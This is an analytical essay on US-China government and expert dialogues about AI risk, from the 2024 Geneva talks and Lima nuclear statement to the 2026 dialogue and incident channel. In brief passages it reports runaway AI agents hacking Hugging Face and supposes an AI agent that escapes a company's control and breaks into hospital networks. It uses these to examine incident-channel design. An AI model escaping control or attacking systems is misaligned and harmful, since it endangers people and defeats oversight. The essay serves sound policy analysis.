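American officials kept expectations low before the talks, telling reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI and did not plan a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They also ruled out any joint technical work and any bargaining over American controls on technology. The Chinese delegation, however, proposed joint research projects and sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology sales, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

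The two governments published separate accounts of the day, and both called the discussion constructive. The American delegation stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese delegation argued that the United Nations should lead on global AI governance and protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

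Four people who attended the talks have since described them more bluntly to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). According to the article, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the clash to the United States sending technical experts to discuss extreme risks while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The official lists of participants only partly support his account. A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the Chinese team, but three of the Chinese bodies present regulate or fund AI.

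American officials disagree about whether the Chinese dismissal was sincere. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders really did find loss of control "a bit abstract", because they were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claims. The evidence from Beijing fits Remler's view better. In March, two months before Geneva, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and other Chinese experts with access to the leadership signed the IDAIS red lines on self-replication and deception there. Either their views had not reached Yang's delegation or it had instructions to discuss something else.

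Nuclear weapons appear to have come up too, although American officials had refused to say in advance whether they would. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chhabra told a Washington conference in June that China had, at Geneva, rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. The newspaper paraphrased that claim and quoted him directly only on the American position, that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". If the paraphrase is accurate, the Chinese government rejected the principle a month after Hass and Kahl had announced that Chinese experts shared it.

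### The agenda that unofficial participants had proposed

In April 2024, Hass and Kahl reported the Brookings-Tsinghua teams' points of agreement and suggested topics for official talks. The first was military AI, where they wanted the governments to discuss keeping human judgment in AI-enabled systems so that an accident would not escalate. They then suggested discussing dangers that both countries face, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and air traffic control, and the use of AI to develop and release dangerous pathogens.

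Their longest list of questions was about disinformation. They asked how a government could find out who had made a deepfake and why, whether developers should label AI-generated media, and what channel officials should use when a fake video made in one country began to spread in the other.

The Geneva talks followed this agenda only loosely. Breaking Defense noted that American officials presented the meeting as part of the civilian discussion of AI safety and did not mention their campaign for responsible military AI, which some 53 countries had joined but China had not. The officials also said election interference was not specifically on the meeting's agenda. The American delegation raised misuse of AI partly as an accusation against China, whereas Hass and Kahl had suggested treating it as a shared vulnerability.

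The April list did not include export controls or the role of the UN, the two subjects that China raised most visibly. Experts on military AI had little reason to include a trade dispute, but export controls mattered most to the Chinese delegation. Participants in the digital economy dialogue had been arguing about chips since before Woodside and might have given officials a better warning.

American goals for the channel overlapped with other unofficial work. According to The Washington Times, the United States wanted to rank the risks of military AI and exchange information about how each side tests its systems. Testing was also the main subject of the retired officers' group, which was meeting in Thailand around the time of the Geneva talks. Its American members had briefed Pentagon officials beforehand. Those briefings may have contributed to the overlap, but the Pentagon had its own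 rules on testing and did not need outsiders to suggest the topic.

### Why there was no second round

After Geneva, both sides appeared willing, at least in public, to continue the talks. Chhabra hoped the channel would stay open, and Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, said in June that the two countries could compare how they align frontier AI with human values. But the Biden administration never held a second round. The next government dialogue on AI came in September 2026, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described it as the countries' first.

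On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass gave the harshest public assessment of the Geneva meeting, calling it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Hass was not one of the officials involved, and he runs a dialogue whose usefulness depends partly on governments needing help to prepare. Still, the four attendees and Singer describe the same mismatch in expectations.

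Two Chinese scholars, Sun and Zhang (2024), also list inconsistent expectations among the problems with the official dialogue in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* They mainly object that Washington wanted to discuss safety while restricting China's access to technology, which they think made Beijing less willing to cooperate. They recommend that the governments authorise Track II talks before each official round to clarify goals and identify disagreements, and after it to review what officials discussed. Sun belongs to CISS, so he has the same interest as Hass in recommending Track II talks.

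Better preparation would have helped less than either man implies. The American delegation had announced in advance that export controls were not negotiable, and the Chinese delegation raised them anyway. Diplomats could have discovered this conflict earlier, but a better agenda would not have resolved it. It might, however, have reserved part of the day for risks that both sides were willing to discuss.

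The American election limited the time available. Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it", which explains the gap from January 2025. Neither government has publicly given a reason for the earlier gap, the eight months after Geneva when Biden was still in office. Sullivan's impression is that Xi and Wang Yi believed talks were needed but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

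### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. They did not sign a joint document, but each government published its own account, and China published two. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) use the same words for the central point: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

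The first Chinese text contains less about AI than the American one. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson released a longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which closely matches the American text.

| Subject | American readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control | They "stressed" it | They "affirmed" it |
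| Risks of AI in general | Address the risks and improve safety | Not mentioned | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly | Not mentioned | The same in substance |

The two Chinese texts probably differ only in emphasis, since the ministry published both on the same morning. But Chinese readers who saw only the main readout would not have learned that Xi had agreed to anything about military AI beyond nuclear weapons. The sentence on nuclear weapons was also the last substantive point in that readout, after long passages on Taiwan and China's right to development.

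Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he also said he saw no imminent danger of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field.

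### What the statement leaves out

The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the sentences around it, which are about AI. The presidents also affirmed a "need", which is weaker than a promise to act. Sullivan described the agreement more strongly on PBS, as a policy of ensuring that the decision would "never be handed over to an AI".

Journalists have sometimes overstated the scope of the Biden-Xi statement. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also covers warning and the sending of orders.

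The most serious omission from the Lima statement is early warning. If software that combines satellite and radar data wrongly reported that a hundred missiles were on their way, a president with ten minutes to respond could order a launch based on that report. This would meet the statement's requirement that a human make the decision, even though the false report was the only reason for the launch.

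Decision-support software raises a similar problem. A program that ranks possible responses could influence a leader by listing retaliation first or by omitting the option to wait. The leader would still choose, but from options that software had drawn up under time pressure.

The presidents also did not mention delivery systems. An uncrewed submarine carrying a nuclear warhead might receive a human order and then travel for days while software chooses the route or even the final target. Whether that counts as human control depends on whether "the decision to use" ends with the order or continues until the warhead explodes.

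Automatic retaliation is even harder to classify. The Washington Times describes a Soviet system called "Dead Hand", reportedly still in service, that can launch missiles if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A government with such a system could argue that a human made the decision when switching it on.

The statement also does not address the danger, described by Qi Haotian of the Tsinghua team, that AI could help one country find the other's nuclear forces and so create pressure to use them early. In that scenario, humans alone would still make the decision to launch. Chinese military writers share this worry, according to The Washington Times.

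In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" can reasonably cover early warning and decision support, and "executing" can cover at least part of delivery. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is not publicly known whether American negotiators asked for the broader wording and failed to get it.

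### The case for unofficial influence

Kahl and Shanahan both connect the Lima statement to unofficial talks, but Shanahan makes the stronger claim. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl named human control of nuclear launch decisions as one of the areas of agreement in his dialogue, and said he was proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle". Taken literally, this means only that the experts agreed before the presidents did. Shanahan told NPR in September 2026 that the agreement would not have been possible without years of quiet Track II talks on the subject.

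The dates give them some support. Hass and Kahl reported the principle as a shared understanding seven months before Lima. The teams had probably been working on the subject for longer, since Schneider recalls that the first scenarios she introduced included AI and nuclear use. The April 2024 version also resembles the presidents' sentence, although the experts also wrote that humans must be "responsible for" the decision and that AI-enabled systems must not control it.

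But the idea predates the dialogue. Shanahan had stated it publicly in 2019, while he was still a serving general, and the three Western nuclear powers made it a joint commitment in 2022. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams may have been the first to secure Chinese agreement, though only among experts.

Sullivan says the nuclear sentence took "nearly a year" to negotiate in the PBS interview, and more than a year in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). The shorter estimate puts the start of negotiations around the end of 2023, and the longer one puts it before the Woodside summit, which would fit the rumours at the time. On either estimate, officials were already negotiating when Hass and Kahl published their list. The experts may have agreed in private much earlier, but no public document shows when.

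Ideas from the dialogue could plausibly have reached both governments. Kahl had recently run policy at the Pentagon, the two think tanks sent summary reports to government departments, and Shanahan's group briefed Pentagon officials. But nobody has produced a memo or described a meeting in which an expert passed this particular principle to a negotiator.

The officials who negotiated the statement have not confirmed the claim. Sullivan has discussed Lima at length and credits official diplomacy. In his essay, he calls Track II discussions "valuable" and says they should continue, but adds that there is no substitute for direct talks between governments. He doesn't credit the unofficial talks with any part in the Lima agreement, though they may have influenced the Chinese side without his knowing. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on his staff, has spoken openly about floating ideas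 through Track II, but the example she gave NPR was the return of military dialogue. No Chinese negotiator has published an account.

### Other explanations for the agreement

American officials were asking Beijing for this commitment directly, so Chinese officials did not need to learn of the idea from a professor at Tsinghua. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, said publicly that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia similar to its own. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) report in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that the United States had urged both countries to match its pledge. Chhabra repeated in June that every country should make the pledge.

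Outside analysts were also familiar with the principle. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of CNAS suggested it as a subject for agreement, according to *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). A week later, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani, 2024) proposed it for future rounds. The experts in the Normandy P5 Initiative had made a similar appeal to all five nuclear powers, probably in December 2023. If an unofficial source did persuade Beijing, it would be hard to say which one.

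China had its own reasons to agree. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing joins international discussions of AI to gain insight and influence and to present itself as a responsible power. The nuclear statement served that last purpose without limiting China's growing arsenal. China had resisted proposals that might have done more. After an arms control meeting in November 2023, it declined a second one and gave no substantive answer to American proposals for missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and rules for avoiding incidents in space. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that Beijing might be willing to discuss AI instead of limits on its weapons.

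Xi may also have wanted a positive result from his last meeting with Biden, since the Chinese accounts heavily emphasized a smooth transition to the next administration. This is speculation, but it would help explain the timing. That September, China had declined to endorse a document with similar nuclear language from a summit on military AI in Seoul. A reporter reminded Sullivan of this in Lima. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making. Pressed on whether China had moved, he said only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside".

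According to Sullivan's essay, Russia was one obstacle. Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and a bilateral agreement with Washington would show that China and Russia differed. Beijing may still have found a text agreed by two leaders easier to accept than one signed by dozens of American partners. The 2024 statement was also narrower than the Western commitment of 2022.

China's refusals in 2024 are hard to reconcile with both Kahl's and Shanahan's accounts. If Chinese experts had prepared their government to accept the principle, it is odd that Beijing apparently rejected it in Geneva a month after Hass and Kahl reported that those experts agreed with it, and was still avoiding similar language in September. The experts' advice could have taken time to reach China's leaders. A simpler explanation is that American officials kept asking and Xi agreed when the wording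 was modest and the occasion suited him.

The evidence therefore supports giving the unofficial talks a little credit. They gave some Chinese specialists with military connections several years to think about the problem, and they showed Americans that the principle was acceptable to at least some people in Beijing. Both would have been useful to a negotiator. Shanahan's claim that the agreement was possible only because of such talks goes well beyond the evidence, and the two governments would probably have agreed on the same sentence without them. Confidential summaries or a Chinese official's memoirs could change that judgment.

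### Whether the statement constrains anyone

Six months before the presidents' statement, Scharre had called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear." The United States already had a stricter policy, so the statement required nothing new from Washington. It was a more significant step for China, whose armed forces had made no comparable pledge, according to Scharre. But little is known publicly about how China uses AI in its nuclear command system, so outsiders can't tell whether Xi gave anything up.

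Sullivan has given somewhat different accounts of how hard the agreement was to reach. In his essay he writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". A month later he told PBS that the agreement was "relatively low hanging fruit". Both can be true, because governments that distrust each other may still need a year to negotiate a principle that few reasonable people would reject.

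The stronger objection is that nobody can check compliance. China-US Focus warned in June 2024 that parallel statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify and enforce. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show whether a person or a program would order the launch. A country that automated the decision would have strong reasons to hide it, and the other country might find out only in a war. The presidents set up no inspections, no exchange of information and no procedure for complaints.

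The statement also depends on future leaders. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump had given any assurance that he would carry out the agreement.

The Biden-Xi statement could still matter inside each government. An officer who proposed automating a launch decision would have to explain why the country should abandon a position its president had taken in public. This restraint is weak, and probably weaker in China, where the public has little chance to hold the armed forces to it. But it is likely to be the only one available until someone finds a way to verify a stronger commitment.

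Sullivan defends the statement mainly as a beginning. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He has since urged both governments to build on it. Some people in the AI industry drew a similar lesson from Lima and advised the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks before attempting a broad agreement.

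## The government dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing Biden's talks on AI, but in 2026 it agreed with Beijing to start its own. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their governments announced a dialogue on AI and an AI incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By one American account, the leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. The Chinese government has described these outcomes in only a few sentences, and most of the detail comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side in trade talks with China.

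### The May summit in Beijing

Before the summit, experts in both countries had asked for official talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for them at Davos in January, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich a month later, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter. On 8 May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that it was time to begin talks because of the security concerns raised by Anthropic's Mythos model.

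Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a government dialogue, but it gave no agenda. Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), Trump spoke of "guardrails", possibly covering chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

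Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They started after about eighteen.

### New York and Washington in September

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for the eighth round of trade talks and also discussed AI. The first Chinese report, which China Daily carried, covered the AI discussion in one sentence. Four days later a commerce ministry spokesman called it the countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, so the dialogue was the first only under that mechanism.

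Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). He told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reports that he hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, naming runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including hackers.

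Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. On its last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, were still describing a summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms:

| Subject | White House | Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency |
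|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

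The American wording comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Both governments referred to a "next" meeting, so they seem to have counted New York as the first.

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement doesn't confirm this, and in the Chinese account of the November summit Xi still referred to artificial intelligence. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, while the White House uses it for AI in general. The difference is probably harmless as long as everyone remembers it, but an official who read the term in the researchers'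 sense could conclude that an accident involving an ordinary targeting program was not an "SI incident" and didn't require a call.

China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry gave few details, and neither government has explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI incident channel.

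American officials quickly sought to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

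### Whether the November round took place

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected to discuss ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working.

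Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention a round of the dialogue, the incident channel or the testing of models. There is no known American readout. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but no official text supports this.

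It is unclear whether the promised round took place. By early December neither government was known to have announced a separate session, a list of participants or a result. The two sides may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round, which would fit Bessent's description on 10 November. Alternatively, officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the meeting may have been postponed. If the round took place, its content is unknown, because Bessent's earlier remarks covered only what he expected to discuss.

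Trade disputes had helped to derail the Geneva talks, but this time they did not stop the leaders from discussing AI. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the large disagreements over chips remained. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

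### Bessent's account of the understanding on military decisions

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and, later in the interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports all three versions.

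The versions would require quite different things. Taken literally, the first covers every decision by a military AI system, including a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. The Pentagon allows such guns to fire automatically, so Trump is unlikely to have agreed to a commitment that broad. The third version covers only the launch of a major operation, which few commanders would leave to software anyway. A general could comply by personally ordering an offensive, even if software then chose thousands of targets during it. Launching a Harpy at a single radar would probably not count as a major operation.

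"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used for the human role in nuclear decisions in their 2024 Lima statement. An officer who approves whatever a program recommends is involved, but Sun Chenghao of CISS had already warned that such approval can become a formality.

China is not known to have confirmed Bessent's account. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control could cover weapons, but according to Xinhua he was saying what the two countries should do, not announcing an agreement, and he did not mention military decisions. The omission of military AI from a first Chinese readout proves little, since the first one from Lima also left it out and a fuller one appeared within hours. This time, no fuller version is known to have followed. More than a week after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that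 neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may have been describing a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or he may have turned Xi's general remark into a military commitment. The evidence is much weaker than for Lima, where both governments published the same sentence. The only source here is a spoken account, in three versions, from Bessent, who does not run the armed forces.

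### What experts told the negotiators

Chinese and American experts both advised keeping the talks modest. In an article published the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of CISS called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises, work on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, also recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms control negotiation, covering cyber threats, misuse of AI for weapons, and reliability failures.

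They differed over what the talks should exclude. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, accepted that talks should stick to high-risk subjects but insisted on reciprocity. She wrote that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. It would be hard to discuss her principles without raising export controls, an obvious example of what she objected to.

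Sun suggested that China and the United States build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed rules. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control was unrealistic, so he wanted the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems. These could cover early warning, which the statement leaves out. In a later essay for CISS, he proposed extending human control to other strategic systems.

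MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because the mismatch between delegations had hampered the Geneva meeting. Such delegations are hard to assemble because responsibility for AI is divided within both governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* counts nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China.

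The two governments avoided this problem by giving the talks to their trade negotiators. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent have direct access to their presidents, which is an advantage, but neither is an AI specialist. The Chinese commerce ministry said that follow-up would take place under the trade mechanism, so the AI talks could collapse if the trade truce does. The arrangement also makes it easy for either side to offer help on AI safety in exchange for a concession on chips or tariffs, which is what MacCarthy and Schonander hoped to prevent.

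### How an incident channel could work

The governments have published no design for the channel, but two papers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describe how it might work. In the broader paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep talking about shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

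Godek and Elmgren's proposed dialogue would have four purposes: to agree on definitions, to share routine information about risks and domestic rules, to set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident, and to review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group, led by representatives appointed by the two governments, would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Reviewing incidents may be the most valuable of the four, because nobody can fully explain an AI failure in the first hour, and a government that received a confused warning would later want to know what had happened.

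Elmgren and Koh focus on the notification itself. They define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. A slow decline in a model's performance would not qualify. Their examples include thieves stealing a frontier model and spreading it around the world, and a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

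Suppose that an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent begins breaking into Chinese hospital networks. In their scheme, the call would go roughly like this:

1. The company tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers. Its technical staff work out what the agent is doing.
2. The State Department, with those staff on hand, contacts the Chinese foreign ministry.
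3. The foreign ministry brings in China's internet regulator, which has the technical knowledge to judge the warning and is close to the leadership. Elmgren and Koh also consider having the regulator take the call itself, which would save time.
4. The Americans describe which systems the agent has entered, how it spreads and whether the company can stop it. The Chinese can ask questions and report what they see in their own networks.

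Elmgren and Koh want officials to stick to technical facts and not use the channel to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. But in this example, Beijing most needs to know that Washington did not order the attack, which is a claim about blame. The American caller could hardly leave it out, and the Chinese official would have little reason to believe it. Participants in the retired officers' Green-Land exercise ran into the same problem. Elmgren and Koh propose using the channel regularly between emergencies, so that each side knows the people who will call and has seen them report small problems honestly.

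The rule on what belongs in the channel would also be hard to apply. The channel would cover accidents, crime and theft by third parties, but not clearly hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. In the first hours of a cyberattack, officials may not know which of these it is, so they would need to call before they could tell whether the incident qualified. Letting them do so would be sensible, since uncertain cases are the most likely to cause a war by mistake.

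Using the channel would also be voluntary. This makes it easier to agree on, because neither government gives anything up, but a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies. It might also have nothing to report, because both countries have poor systems for collecting reports of AI incidents at home, as Elmgren and Koh concede. They would start the channel anyway, because they expect the risks to grow faster than those systems.

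Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a discouraging record. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the line between the two capitals went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent already inside a network. China did not use that line during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In retaliation for the visit, it also cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement, which Godek and Elmgren use as their model. The agreement shows that talks can resume after an interruption, but not that they will be available during a crisis.

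Elmgren and Koh think civilian agencies would be less exposed to such interruptions than armed forces, so they would have civilian agencies run the channel. Godek and Elmgren would let it cover military cybersecurity, and would adapt the existing defence channels for AI accidents in the physical world. Under either plan, the defence line would probably handle an incident in which a drone strayed and killed a pilot. Participants in the military dialogues have worried about this kind of incident since 2019, and the new AI channel might not cover it. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications could fill the gap if it covers AI.

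The two governments have settled very little. They have not announced who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, how quickly the other side should respond or whether companies must report accidents to the officials who make the calls. Nor have they announced that anyone has used it.

### Where the ideas came from

All the main outcomes of 2026 resemble earlier unofficial proposals. None passes all four tests of transfer.

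| Outcome | Earlier unofficial proposals | Possible route to officials | Confirmation by an official | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Brookings-Tsinghua teams, 2020; INHR group, 2025 | Summary reports to both governments | None known | AI incidents of 2026; older hotlines |
| Exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expected | Retired officers, 2024; National Committee dialogue, 2025 | Texts sent to agencies | None known | American aims for the 2024 talks |
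| Humans in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Brookings-Tsinghua teams, 2020; Sun, 2026 | CISS essays written for the new talks | None known | Pentagon policy; the Lima statement |
| Loss of control as a subject for leaders | IDAIS, from 2023; National Committee dialogue, 2025 | Chinese signatories who advise the government | None known | Chinese policy since 2021; AI incidents of 2026 |

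The incident channel has the longest unofficial history. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams favoured a crisis mechanism in 2020, and the INHR group proposed official technical contacts in 2025. Xiao and Cai called for communication about incidents in May 2026, and Elmgren and Koh published their design before the governments agreed on a channel. There were so many proposals that officials could easily have picked up the idea from unofficial experts, but no single dialogue has a strong claim to credit. Officials already had a nuclear-age hotline to Beijing and could also have thought of another without help.

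Proposals from the weeks around a summit are especially poor evidence of influence. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, named AI as an area in which the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability". Four days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit reported that the presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The essay is unlikely to have persuaded both presidents in four days. The institute probably knew which phrase the Chinese government meant to use. Xiao's and Cai's proposals could also reflect what they knew of official thinking, in which case the experts got the ideas from the government.

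The AI incidents of that summer are a strong rival explanation for the channel. Runaway AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, and Bessent discussed the attack in the same interview in which he described the emergency line. He blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents, and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. He did not say that the attack had led to the channel, but it was a recent example of the kind of incident the channel was meant to handle. The presidents had already decided in May to hold a dialogue, so the attack can't explain that decision. Elmgren and Koh instead trace the American change of mind on frontier risks to Mythos. They also point out that China's national emergency plan of 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Beijing had its own reasons to want early warning.

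There is less evidence that companies shaped the result, and no company is known to have lobbied for the channel. Some people in the AI industry had advised the Trump administration to seek narrow agreements with China, and the channel is narrow. But that September, American AI companies publicly asked for a global agreement to slow the most advanced work. Trump rejected slowing down because he thought it would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press.

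The leaders' own politics probably explain more. Trump and Xi expected to meet four times in 2026, the last time in Miami in December, and they needed something to announce at each meeting. A dialogue and a telephone line let both look responsible without restricting any company or weapon. That would explain why the governments agreed on the channel within days but left its design for later. Unofficial dialogues could still have had influence, since leaders looking for a modest result are likely to choose from ideas that experts have already made familiar.

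The evidence that unofficial dialogues led to the planned exchange on testing is weak. Bessent announced the exchange at the National Committee, whose digital economy dialogue had recommended compatible testing methods a year earlier and sent its text to both governments. Speaking there shows that he knew the organisation, but not that he had read its recommendations. American officials had already wanted to compare testing methods in 2024, before the dialogue made its recommendation. If the exchange goes ahead, Bessent's interest in non-state actors will push it towards tests for misuse, which are riskier to share than tests for loss of control.

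Sun's proposal fits Bessent's account of the military understanding quite well. Five months after CISS published Sun's essay, Bessent described an agreement that extended human control beyond nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon already required human judgment over the use of force, so an American negotiator could have proposed the understanding based on existing US policy. Beijing also has not confirmed that it agreed to anything, so Sun's advice may not have been adopted.

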